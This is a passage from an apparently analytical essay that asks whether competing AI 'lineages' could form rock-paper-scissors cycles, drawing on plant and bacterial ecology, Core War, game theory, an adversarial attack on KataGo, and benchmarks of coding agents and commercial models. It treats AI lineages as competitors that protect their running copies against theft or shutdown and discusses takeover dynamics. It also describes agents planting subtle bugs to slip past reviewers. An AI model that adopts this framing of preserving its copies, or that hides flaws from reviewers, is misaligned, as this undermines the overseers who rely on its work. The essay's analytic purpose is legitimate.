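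Some pairs of species could coexist, so neither was a clear winner. Godoy and colleagues first asked which species in each pair would win if the two had no niche differences, and found that 126 of the 816 possible trios, or 15.4 percent, were cyclic. When they instead left out every trio containing a pair that could coexist, 18.9 percent of the remaining trios were cyclic. Both figures are significantly below the 25 percent expected if coin tosses decided each winner, though they acknowledge that coin tosses may not be the right comparison. A 1993 review by Shipley, mostly of greenhouse experiments, had found even fewer cycles.

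The cycles also did little to keep species together. The model predicted stable coexistence for only four trios, three of them hierarchies, and for no larger group. Cyclic trios were more likely than hierarchies to have a balance point that included all three species (2.4 percent versus 1.0 percent), but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

Godoy and colleagues suspect that the cycles failed because they were so lopsided. A cycle stabilizes best when each member beats the next by a similar margin, but among these plants the stronger species' advantage ranged from 3 percent to a factor of nearly 65,000.

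The four trios that could coexist had more similar leaves, roots and seeds than trios picked at random, perhaps because contests between very different plants tend to be one-sided. *Diversity begets diversity in competition for space* likewise reports that, among 37 wood-decay fungi grown on agar, species displaced each other most when their competitive traits differed widely. A lasting cycle among AI lineages may therefore be difficult to establish, because similar competitors tend to form a hierarchy, as the theory above explains, and very different ones may form cycles too uneven to last.

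The study covered only one year in a fairly uniform field, and more varied ground might allow more cycles and more coexistence. Its model tracks how many plants there are but not where they grow, so it leaves out how local contact can help a cycle persist.

### Why abundance can mislead

*Intransitive competition is widespread in plant communities and maintains their species richness* (Soliveres, Maestre and colleagues, 2015) found intransitive competition at more than 65 percent of sites in two large data sets, one from drylands and one from agricultural grasslands. Intransitive competition was associated with more species.

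They inferred which species beat which from how abundant each one was. Suppose three plants each cover a third of a field. If the ground is the same everywhere and a better competitor always replaces a worse one, a hierarchy would end with one species covering the whole field, so the even shares suggest a cycle. However, wet, dry and shady patches that each suit a different plant could produce the same shares.

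Godoy and colleagues object that this method leaves no room for niche differences, so it cannot compare cycles with the main alternative explanation. They add that it assumes fairly uniform surroundings and fixed chances of one species replacing another. This objection seems to rule out treating the 65 percent figure as a measurement of how common cycles are, but it doesn't show that the sites lacked cycles.

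But the method does not always find cycles. *Patterns of association of native and exotic boring polychaetes* applied an abundance-based analysis to worms that bore into shells along the coast of Chile and found a hierarchy in every region. The top species in the north was different from the one in the south. Two AI lineages could similarly divide national markets, with each leading in some of them.

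Part of the disagreement about plants may also arise because Soliveres and colleagues counted sites, while Godoy and colleagues counted trios. If one cycle is enough to make a site intransitive, then tossing a coin to decide the winner between each pair of species would make 63 percent of sites intransitive with only four species per site. The Californian grassland, with 126 cyclic trios, would also count as intransitive. Sites with more species also contain more trios, so a raw count of cycles would rise with the number of species even if cycles did nothing to preserve species.

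### Bacteria that coexist without cycles

Bacteria are easier than plants to test in pairs. Higgins, Friedman and colleagues studied 20 strains that live together in soil (*Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy*, 2017). They found a strong hierarchy and no significant sign of cycles in several laboratory environments. When they put all 20 strains together, only three survived, all among the strongest competitors. The team concluded that something missing from the laboratory, such as changing conditions or separate patches of soil, must preserve the others in nature.

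Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, started instead with 12 communities of bacteria that already coexisted stably in the laboratory. They ran hundreds of contests between pairs of species from these communities and used automated image analysis to measure how much of each remained. In most pairs one species eliminated the other, and the species formed a strong hierarchy. Yet the same species coexisted in the full community under identical conditions. Co-author Alvaro Sánchez said the experiments ruled out rock-paper-scissors as the explanation, according to *microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts*, a news release from the Spanish research centre CNB-CSIC.

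*Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* puts the share of cyclic trios at 0 to 0.3 percent in these two sets of experiments and a third on human gut bacteria. Lower-ranked species eliminated higher-ranked ones in only 1 to 3 percent of contests that had a loser. The paper cites 2023 work on bryozoans, small animals that grow over rock and over one another, as further evidence that cycles are rare. By contrast, a 1975 study by Jackson and Buss of invertebrates competing for space on coral reefs reported one of the early examples of rock-paper-scissors in nature.

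If there is no cycle, the weaker species must survive in some other way. For example, a third species might hold back the stronger one. In this invented example, A, B and C each have a natural growth rate of 1 and would level off at a population of 1 if alone.

- A reduces B's growth rate by 1.2 per unit of A. When A is at 1, B shrinks and dies out.
- A and C reduce each other's growth rates by 0.5 per unit, so these two can coexist, each at two thirds.
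- B and C do not affect each other, and B reduces A's growth rate by only 0.2 per unit.

With C present, A settles at two thirds and reduces B's growth rate by only 0.8, so B can grow. The three populations then settle at about 0.59 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.71 for C. Only one of the three pairs has a loser, so there is no cycle. Indirect effects like this one also allowed species to coexist in the simulated communities described earlier, even where most pairs could not do so alone.

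Protection by a third competitor is probably a more promising route to multipolarity than a cycle. A weak AI lineage that the leader would eliminate in a straight contest could survive if a third lineage took enough customers or chips from the leader. But the weak lineage would then die out if the third one did.

Cycles may be more common in bacteria than experiments have found. Bäcker and colleagues note that many laboratory experiments deliberately remove spatial structure, and that experiments that keep it often give very different results. Pairwise tests also miss cases where a third species changes which of two others wins. *Higher‐Order Interactions Can Promote Coexistence by Rewiring Intransitivities Into Competitive Networks* proposes that such effects can create cycles.

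Chang and colleagues tested bacteria from communities that had already stabilized, which could also have affected their results. If cycles tend to lose members in laboratory cultures, as the colicin cycle did in a shaken flask, most would have disappeared before anyone tested the pairs. A survey of the AI lineages on the market would have the same problem, because it would include only those that had survived.

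### Separating a cycle's effect from niche differences

A community that contains a cycle may keep all its species for other reasons. Simulations in *The effects of intransitive competition on coexistence* show that a cycle can make coexistence more or less stable, depending partly on how many species it contains and how it is arranged.

One way to measure the cycle's contribution is to remove the niche differences from a model and see whether the species still coexist. Godoy and colleagues did this with a standard measure of niche overlap. If α<sub>ij</sub> is the harm that one individual of species j does to species i, the overlap between the two species is

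ρ = √(α<sub>ij</sub>α<sub>ji</sub> / α<sub>ii</sub>α<sub>jj</sub>)

The top of the fraction is the harm the species do to each other, and the bottom is the harm each does to its own kind. An overlap of 1 means no niche difference. Dividing α<sub>ij</sub> and α<sub>ji</sub> by ρ brings the overlap to 1 but leaves their ratio unchanged, so the stronger species keeps the same advantage. When the team did this for all the plants, no group of three or more could coexist, whether or not it contained a cycle.

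The same calculation shows how much the cycle in May and Leonard's model depends on niche differences. In the earlier example of a steady balance, α was 0.5 and β was 1.2. Each population's harm to itself is 1, so the overlap is √(0.5 × 1.2), or about 0.77. Dividing both numbers by 0.77 gives about 0.65 and 1.55. Their sum, 2.2, is above the limit of 2, so the steady balance is lost.

No other choice of numbers avoids this. An overlap of 1 means that α × β = 1, and two different positive numbers whose product is 1 always add up to more than 2. In this model, a cycle therefore never produces a steady balance without some niche differences. Limited movement can protect a cycle in other models, but where every competitor meets every other, a lasting balance among AI lineages would probably depend a good deal on customers having different needs.

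### A base rate for AI lineages

If we knew nothing about how three AI lineages compete, these surveys would suggest that the chance they form a cycle is between almost zero and one in five. The range is wide because plants and bacteria gave such different results, and neither is an obviously better model for AI. In theory, cycles become more likely as more factors limit the competitors, so the chance could be closer to one in five if AI systems compete on capability, cost, speed and defence, and lower if they compete mostly on capability.

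A group of five lineages contains ten trios. At the rate Godoy and colleagues found among plants, between one and two of those trios would be cyclic on average. At the highest rate from the bacterial experiments, you would expect one cyclic trio in about 33 such groups.

Cycles that let all their members persist are even rarer. The model predicted stable coexistence for just one of the 126 cyclic trios among the Californian plants, and only with the help of niche differences.

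A cycle may also fail to prevent a takeover if a competitor outside it can beat every member. In one group of four plants, three species formed a cycle, but *Medicago polymorpha*, a relative of alfalfa, was a stronger competitor than all three. Three AI lineages could likewise form a cycle and all be displaced by a fourth.

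## Controlled contests between AI agents

Plants and bacteria provide only limited evidence of how often AI lineages would form cycles. Researchers can also have AI agents compete directly in games and programming contests, repeated hundreds or thousands of times. Cycles appear in these contests, mostly when programs train against a single opponent. In two recent tournaments between coding agents, cycles were rarer than they would be if coin tosses decided the winners.

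### Rock, paper and scissors in computer memory

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which players write small programs, called *warriors*, that fight inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a ring of typically 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator puts the warriors in random places and runs one instruction from each in turn. Nothing protects a warrior's code, so a rival can overwrite part of it with an instruction that halts any process that executes it. The last warrior still running wins.

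Players traditionally sort warriors into three types and name them after the hand game, with stone in place of rock.

| Type | Method | Usually beats | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Copies itself all over the memory | Stone | It makes copies faster than blind bombing destroys them |
| Stone | Drops harmful instructions at regular intervals without looking | Scissors | It is small and fast, and its bombs distract a scanner |
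| Scissors | Scans the memory for the enemy and attacks what it finds | Paper | Targeted attacks can disable even a warrior with many copies |

These are tendencies, and a well-written warrior can beat the type that usually beats it. But the cycle comes from the kind of trade-offs the first premise requires. A scanner needs more code than a bomber, which makes it slower and easier to hit, and a warrior that spends its time copying itself is poor at eliminating opponents.

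In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. Each run began with one human-written warrior. The model wrote new warriors and altered existing ones, the simulator tested them against the opponent, and the best became the champion. In later rounds, each new warrior had to defeat earlier champions, which did not change. The team sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and saved the best of each kind so that the search would not settle on one kind too early.

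The team varied how many earlier champions each new warrior faced, then counted the trios of champions that formed cycles. There were 77 percent fewer cycles when each new warrior faced ten earlier champions instead of one.

Suppose three champion warriors are trained in sequence, each only against the one before it. The second should beat the first and the third should beat the second, but the training doesn't determine whether the third beats the first. If the first wins, the three form a cycle. Training against a longer list of opponents makes the first champion one of the third's opponents. Some cycles can still survive, partly because each new warrior fought all its predecessors at once, and a warrior can do well against a group but lose to one of its members in single combat.

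An AI developer that tested each release only against the market leader might likewise remain vulnerable to another rival, which broader testing could prevent. However, without a starting figure, a fall of 77 percent doesn't show whether cycles were ever more common than the 25 percent of trios that would form cycles if coin tosses decided each contest.

More rounds also made the warriors more versatile. In a separate test with only one round of training, the team evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the specialists could beat or tie with 96 percent of the 294, but a single specialist could do so against only 28 percent on average. Over many rounds, champions kept improving against human-written warriors they had never faced. One evolved warrior defeated 80 percent of them and tied with another 4 percent. Another combined copying and bombing, so a warrior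 can belong to more than one of the traditional types.

The 96 runs started from different warriors, but their champions gradually became more alike in behaviour, measured by their results against 317 human-written warriors. Their code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in different animals, but they call the pressure towards convergence weak. It shows up only when they combine many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Competition in this game seems to favour all-rounders, which works against a cycle of specialists, but it did not produce a program that beat everything. Even the warrior that defeated 80 percent of its human-written opponents lost to about 15 percent.

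### Why cycles might thin out near the top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that in the games people like to play, cycles are common at middling skill and rare among the best players. The spinning top is a picture of all possible strategies for a game, arranged with the strongest at the top, and its width at each height shows the amount of rock-paper-scissors at that level. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because average players have many styles that counter one another. The shape narrows again near the top because skill decides most games there.

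The precise version of the hypothesis divides a game's strategies into *layers*. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. From the top layer down, the number of strategies per layer rises or stays level until the largest layer, then falls or stays level. The next table shows an invented game with 13 strategies.

| Layer | Strategies | Most three-way cycles possible |
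|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 (weakest) | 1 | 0 |

Even if every layer contains as many cycles as it can hold, only 7 of the game's 286 trios (2.4 percent) are cyclic. Any game fits the definition if you put all its strategies in one layer, so the hypothesis is informative only about games with many layers.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle can be very wide. If two players can signal to each other through their moves before the game is decided, each strategy can identify itself, look up its opponent in a prearranged table, and win or lose on purpose as the table specifies. In tic-tac-toe, 47 strategies can produce any table of results this way, and Go has a cycle at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies long. But nobody would enter a competition with a strategy that loses on purpose, so huge cycles in a game do not mean that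 serious competitors will form any.

The evidence for the spinning-top shape comes from nine games. Eight were small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. For each, the team created about 1,000 agents that searched ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose. To measure the shape's width, they found the group of strategies used in an unbeatable mixture, set that group aside, and repeated the process with the rest. In all eight board games, the groups were largest at middling strength.

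The ninth game was the video game StarCraft II, with results from 900 agents that DeepMind produced while training its program AlphaStar. The shape was similar, but Czarnecki and colleagues warn that it may reflect the training more than the game. Because every later agent had trained to beat the earliest ones, the earliest agents looked as if they were trying to lose.

The team also simulated learning by starting with a group of the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest available agent that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through strategies, while groups above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest ones. As in the Core War result, a wider range of opponents helped agents escape the cycles.

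If AI competition has this shape, the leading lineages should form few cycles, provided they are close to the best possible play. An agent can reach that level in tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows how far today's best AI systems are from the best possible ones. The leaders of an AI race could still be in the wide middle, where cycles are more common. They may also form few cycles because they are similar, as Cebra and Strang's theory predicts.

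Some games do not have this shape. In *Blotto*, each player divides a fixed number of units among several fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. With six units and three fields, a division of 3, 2 and 1 loses to 1, 3 and 2, which loses to 2, 1 and 3, which loses to 3, 2 and 1, each time by two fields to one. The groups in Blotto keep growing as the strategies get stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues regard it as a game for theorists rather than one people play for fun, but it closely resembles AI developers dividing a fixed budget among capability, low price, speed and defence.

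So the trade-offs in the first premise could produce cycles even among very strong competitors, as long as their budgets are equal. A 50% larger budget is enough to end the cycle, because a player with nine units can put three on each field and beat every possible division of six.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

The program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and then won more than 97 percent of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. But the attacker never became good at Go. Amateurs can beat it, and KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle.

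The attack leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. Human players would normally notice the danger, but KataGo does not detect it until it is too late to save the stones.

This result fits poorly with the spinning-top model. Under the strict definition, cycles can occur only within a layer, so a superhuman program, an amateur and a program that loses to amateurs must all be in the same layer. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledged that real games do not divide so neatly. Their looser version requires only that a stronger group do at least as well as a weaker one when both choose their best mixture of strategies, so a member of the weaker group can still beat a member of the stronger one. They also expected cycles to cause more trouble for AI training than for human players.

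This contest supports the second premise more strongly than any other here. A competitor that is worse than the leader in almost every way can still win by specializing in exploiting the leader's weakness. A small AI lineage might likewise hold off a much more capable one if it found a reliable way to make the stronger system fail.

But human experts easily broke the cycle by learning the attack and using it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. A player who can do that beats both programs, so the cycle becomes a hierarchy with the human at the top. In the toxin experiments, a sensitive cell needed a mutation to become resistant, and that mutation usually slowed its growth. A Go player faces no similar trade-off when learning a new attack, and AI developers could probably copy many of each other's methods just as easily.

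The blind spot itself has been much harder to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on positions that resemble the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the type of neural network. Some protected against the earlier attacks, but none held up against an attacker newly trained to beat the defended program. A lineage with a big lead in general ability may therefore remain open to specialized attacks for a long time, at least if attackers can practise on a copy of it.

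### Tournaments between coding agents

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran 1,680 tournaments among eight language models from that year. The models wrote programs to play for them in six arenas, including Core War, poker and a tank battle. Each tournament had 15 rounds, and between rounds each model could study records of earlier rounds and revise its code. Every pair of models met in ten tournaments per arena.

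No model was best everywhere. The table gives the ratings of the top three, where a higher number means a stronger record.

| Arena | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 1470 | 1357 | 1339 |
| Core War | 1641 | 1348 | 1199 |
| Halite | 1408 | 1576 | 1522 |
| Poker | 1248 | 1277 | 1599 |
| RoboCode | 1361 | 1338 | 1409 |
| RobotRumble | 1423 | 1309 | 1293 |

Ratings like these cannot show a cycle within one arena, because they put all the models on a single scale. But the six arenas can be treated as six axes, with the same rule as in the earlier four-lineage example, where whoever leads on more axes wins. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads o3 in four arenas, and o3 leads GPT-5 in four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each lead the other in three. If GPT-5 had led Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one more arena, the top three models would have formed a cycle.

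Across all eight models, however, the same rule gives a hierarchy. Of the 28 pairs, 25 have a leader and three are tied, and all 25 results fit a single ranking. None of the 38 trios without a tied pair is cyclic, whereas coin tosses would make nine or ten of them cyclic on average. A model that writes good code for one game usually writes good code for the others too, so the models' relative strengths do not vary enough between arenas to produce a cycle.

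Yang and colleagues also had six models play Core War at once. The winner changed from one round to the next 48 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when two models played. This turnover does not by itself show rock-paper-scissors competition. The models ranked in much the same order as before, and if six equal players won at random, the winner would change even more often, in five rounds out of six.

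The models also didn't often find a counter to whatever had just beaten them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 percent of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model loses most often to its strongest opponents and then meets the same opponent again in the next round. Still, most of the models rarely tested their changes before the next round, and the models sometimes invented reasons for their losses.

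In a newer tournament, *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests attack and defence more directly by having coding agents hide bugs from one another. One agent adds a feature containing a subtle bug to a real software project. The other reviews the change without any hint that there is a bug, and wins the turn if its corrected version passes all the tests, including secret ones for the bug. Otherwise the first agent wins. Before the review, a fresh copy of the first agent has to repair the bug under the same conditions, which keeps out most bugs that are impossible to find. Each agent plays each role in 15 of a match's 30 turns.

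Each of the eleven entrants combined a language model with a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools and runs its commands. Ten of them played a full round-robin, and the eleventh joined later for five matches.

The win totals of those ten are enough to put an upper limit on the number of three-way cycles. In a trio without draws, either one member beats both of the others, which makes a hierarchy, or the three form a cycle. An entrant with w wins has beaten w(w − 1)/2 pairs of rivals, so adding these numbers up for all the entrants gives the number of hierarchies. After allowing for the seven draws, at most 10 of the 120 trios can be cycles, compared with the 30 expected if every match had been a coin toss.

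The totals also imply at least one three-way cycle, though such cycles were much less common than chance alone would produce. The winner, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness, lost one match. In nearly every set of results that fits the totals, the entrant that beat it lost to an entrant the winner had beaten. The only other possibility contains a different cycle.

Even those cycles may be due to chance. The ratings have such wide margins of error that no two neighbours in the final ranking are clearly different, and the top six entrants form a loose group. If those six were equal, chance would make 5 of their 20 trios cyclic on average. A second tournament from the same study shows how convincing such a cycle can look. It ran the same three models under each of three harnesses and added up the points.

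| Harnesses | Points |
|---|---|
| Claude Code against Codex CLI | 46–44 |
| Codex CLI against mini-swe-agent | 46–44 |
| mini-swe-agent against Claude Code | 49–41 |

Minn and colleagues say this seemingly perfect rock-paper-scissors pattern is consistent with sampling noise. The first harness leads by two points, but the margin of error runs from a 16-point deficit to a 22-point lead.

### Attack and defence together

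SWE-Duel also bears on the first premise, because it scores attack and defence separately. Eight of the eleven entrants each had at least one rival that was ahead of them on both.

| Entrant | Turns won as author | Turns won as reviewer | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI | 11.3% | 98.7% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent | 27.3% | 88.7% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with mini-swe-agent | 18.5% | 91.9% | 5 |

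Among these three, a better attacker was a worse defender, as the premise requires. Across the whole field, better attackers were mostly better defenders. The three weakest reviewers were also the three weakest authors, so general ability seems to have raised both scores, which can hide a trade-off between attack and defence.

In another small tournament, one upgrade improved both attack and defence. Minn and colleagues compared three successive versions of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The newest, GLM-5.3, beat its predecessors in 11 of 28 turns as author and lost only 2 of 25 as reviewer. GLM-5.2 narrowly beat GLM-5.1, so the three versions form a hierarchy. The samples are small, but an outside reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also failed on 43 percent of the newest version's bugs and only 4 percent of the older versions'. The fourth premise has to rule out this kind of simultaneous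 improvement.

Some attacks worked better against particular opponents. Kimi K2.7 Code won 18 percent of its contested turns as author, but none of its 13 bugs got past GLM-5.2, a mid-ranking reviewer. Minn and colleagues suggest that it had done well mainly against a few weaker reviewers. Beating weaker opponents strengthens a hierarchy, whereas a cycle needs a low-ranked agent that can beat the leader, as KataGo's attacker could.

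### What the contests leave out

The scores in these tournaments do not account for cost. GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI cost $642 to run in SWE-Duel, nearly ten times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $67. A customer with many projects to check might prefer the cheaper reviewer, so their ranking could reverse in a market. Minn and colleagues partly corrected for this by limiting every entrant to the same amount of output, and GPT-5.5, entered under two harnesses, still took the top two places for repairing bugs. But they did not set an equal limit on spending, and models differ in the price of the same amount of output. In CodeClash, every model got the same number of editing steps per round, so a cheaper model could not use its lower price to make more attempts.

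The winners also gain no copies, and the losers lose none. MiniMax M3 lost nine of its ten matches in SWE-Duel, and its numbers did not change. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, defeated champions stayed on as opponents, so a type could not die out just because it lost. A table of wins and losses can therefore show that a cycle exists, which is the second premise, but it provides almost no evidence for the third, that a cycle keeps its members from dying out. In the replicator equation, that depends on how much a winner gains compared with how much a loser loses, and these contests measure neither.

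Core War comes closest to real displacement, because a warrior can fill the memory with copies of itself and destroy those of its rival. But the simulator clears the memory after each battle, so both sides start afresh. In Tierra, an older system that Kumar and colleagues mention, programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for processor time, and parasites evolved. Running three types of Core War warrior in a version of Tierra, with the survivors of each battle supplying the population for the next, would test the third premise much more directly than any tournament has.

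## Deployed AI models compared on capability, cost, speed and defence

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can compare it with its rivals, including on price and speed, which the tournaments between coding agents left out. These comparisons show trade-offs and a few cycles, but developers often improve their models in several ways at once, and so far their rivals have soon done the same.

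### Cycles in people's votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed language models a question and vote for the better answer. Its ranking gives each model a single rating. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) tested whether such ratings can explain the votes.

The test splits the results into a ranked component and a cyclic component, as Cebra and Strang did. It measures each result in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, so an even contest scores 0 and a model with 82 percent of the votes scores about 1.5. The table shows a three-model case with the same proportions as one of Xing's examples. The best-fitting ratings are 0.8 for A, 1.0 for B and 0 for C.

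| Contest | Votes for the first model | Log odds | Difference in ratings | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 57% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| B against C | 82% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C against A | 43% | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

Differences in ratings always add up to zero around a loop. The log odds here add up to 1.5, so no set of ratings can match them, and the method divides the 1.5 equally among the three contests.

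The cyclic component makes up 31 percent of the sum of the squared log odds, yet A beats both rivals and B beats C, so the three models form a hierarchy. The ratings put B above A, although A wins their direct contest. A cyclic component therefore doesn't prove a cycle exists. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) makes the same distinction in a study of dominance among animals. A ranking exists whenever the majority results contain no cycle, even if no set of ratings reproduces the exact win rates.

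Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, then dropped the ties (31 percent of the votes) and every pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 32 models, covering 74 of their 496 possible pairs.

The cyclic component was 4.2 percent. Chance would produce some cyclic component even if the ratings were exactly right, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times on that assumption. The simulations averaged 2.5 percent, and fewer than 1 percent of them reached the observed figure (p = 0.008). The result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, and it was no longer significant once Xing also included pairs with fewer votes. No single trio of models stood out as a cycle.

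There probably is a cyclic component, but it is small and may come from the voters. Xing attributes it to people noticing some differences between answers more easily than others, but acknowledges that pooling many people's votes on many questions could produce a cyclic component by itself. The models are also old, and include Claude 2.1 and early versions of GPT-4. Voters pay nothing to vote, and losing a vote doesn't reduce the number of copies of a model.

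### What the most capable model gives up

The Intelligence Index, from the company Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one capability score. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's newest model scores 65 at its highest effort setting, first among 74 models. It is also the most expensive of 73 models to run, at $26.54 per task, and the second slowest, at 44.1 minutes per task compared with a median of 12.9.

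Customers can partly choose where they fall on what looks like a strong trade-off. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, at five effort settings, which control how much text the model produces while it works. On an older edition of the index, its score rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, while its output grew elevenfold. One setting below the maximum, it scored 65 at $2.72 per task. The maximum setting added one point and raised the cost by 38 percent, to $3.76.

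Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that customers can also pay double to make Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times as fast. A lineage therefore covers a range of capability, cost and speed, unlike a strain of bacteria, which has one growth rate.

The next table compares three other recent models. Developers charge by the *token*, a small piece of text. The guessing rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it didn't get right.

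| Model | Capability score | Price per million output tokens | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $40 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $20 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $10 | 55% |

The less capable models are also cheaper, as the first premise requires, while their guessing rates do not track capability or price. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, between the first two models, but Artificial Analysis measured its guessing rate at only 11 percent in October.

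No developer leads on both capability and cost. A model is on the *cost frontier* if no rival is at least as capable for less money. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), most of the models on this frontier are OpenAI's, and the rest are from Anthropic and Meta. For every Google model at that time, some other model scored at least as high at no greater cost. A customer who cared about guessing might still have preferred Gemini 4 Carbon, so a model that loses on capability and cost can still be better in other ways.

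Many customers may not care about small differences in capability. Mowshowitz judged that for most purposes Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token. If customers then choose by price, their choices can produce cycles, as described earlier.

### A cycle among real models

Cycles are easier to look for when many models are measured in the same way. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to write programs in seven programming languages. One set of tasks had 99 puzzles, and each model had to write 693 programs for these. The other set had ten programs that need heavy computation. The team checked whether each program worked, then measured its running time, energy use and memory.

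GPT-6 Astra did best on those three measures. No other model's code was significantly better on any of them in either set, and on the puzzles GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 of the 12 other models. But it didn't lead on cost, as two smaller OpenAI models cost 8 to 12 times less per working program.

Rua and colleagues also recorded how long each model took to write its programs, so the models can be compared on capability, cost and speed. As in the four-lineage example, the competitor ahead on more axes wins. By this rule, three models from different developers form a cycle on the puzzles.

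| Model | Programs that worked | Cost per working program | Hours to write all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97.4% | $0.0033 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | $0.0049 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | $0.0274 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.1% | $0.0075 | 0.9 |

DeepSeek's model beats Google's on capability and cost. Google's beats GPT-5.5 on cost and speed, and GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek's on capability and speed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is outside this cycle and beats all three models in it, as *Medicago polymorpha* did among the Californian plants.

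The cycle is fragile. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek's model in capability by only seven programs out of 693. On the heavy computations, Gemini 3.8 Flash beats DeepSeek's model on all three axes, so the cycle disappears.

Among all 13 models, there are 275 trios in which every pair has a winner under the same rule. Of these, 17 (6 percent) are cyclic, and seven of the 17 contain models from three different developers. That is about as many cycles as you would expect if capability, cost and speed were unrelated. If each ranked the models in an independent random order, a majority of the three would produce a cycle in one trio out of 18, or 5.6 percent. Deciding each pair by coin toss would make 25 percent of trios cyclic, but random rankings are a better comparison.

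That is still more than in the CodeClash tournaments, where comparing models across six arenas gave no cycles. Models that program well aren't usually cheap, so including cost makes cycles more likely, though not common.

Rua and colleagues' price for GPT-6 Astra, $25 per million output tokens, needs correcting. Artificial Analysis reports that its successor costs $40 after a 20 percent cut, which implies an earlier price of $50. Doubling GPT-6 Astra's cost barely changes the result, leaving 18 of 264 trios cyclic.

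The rule itself is a bigger problem. Under it, GPT-5.4 mini beats every model except GPT-5.6 Luna because it is cheap and fast, even though it got only 34 percent of the heavy computations right. Few customers with difficult work would choose a model this way. If they all required a minimum capability first, some of these contests would never take place.

### Why defence has no column

None of these comparisons includes defence. Developers test whether their models resist requests designed to get around their rules, or malicious instructions hidden in a document. A single ranking on these tests would be hard to trust, because developers often use different attacks, and an attack that fails today may work after someone improves it, as happened with KataGo.

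These tests also don't measure how well a lineage can protect its running copies, which the argument depends on. A lineage loses copies if someone breaks into its data centres, steals its models or shuts them down. Its defence depends on the developer's computer security, staff and government as well as on the model, and developers have good reason not to publish the details.

The closest comparable scores are for finding bugs. In SWE-Duel, better attackers were mostly better defenders, which suggests that a more capable lineage could be better at securing its own software. If so, defence and capability would rise together, removing one of the most likely trade-offs behind a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

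### How far one score explains capability

Capability itself might involve trade-offs, with one model better at mathematics and another at programming. If a single general factor explained nearly all the differences in capability between models, capability would be a single dimension, and any cycle would have to involve cost, speed or defence.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an overall capability score and separate scores for particular subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and scored a record 170 in mathematics. Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

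The newer versions also lead in different areas, so a single score for each model cannot fully explain the differences between them. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at building interactive 3D scenes, controlling robots and one test of scientific research, while Fable 5.2 led in physics reasoning and factual knowledge.

But these differences are between two models near the top, and a general factor could still account for most of the gap between them and much weaker models. A reversal between two leaders also isn't a cycle, which needs at least three models. Capability therefore looks like one main axis with some variation around it, which leaves a little room for cycles among the top models and less among weaker ones.

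### Improving on every axis at once

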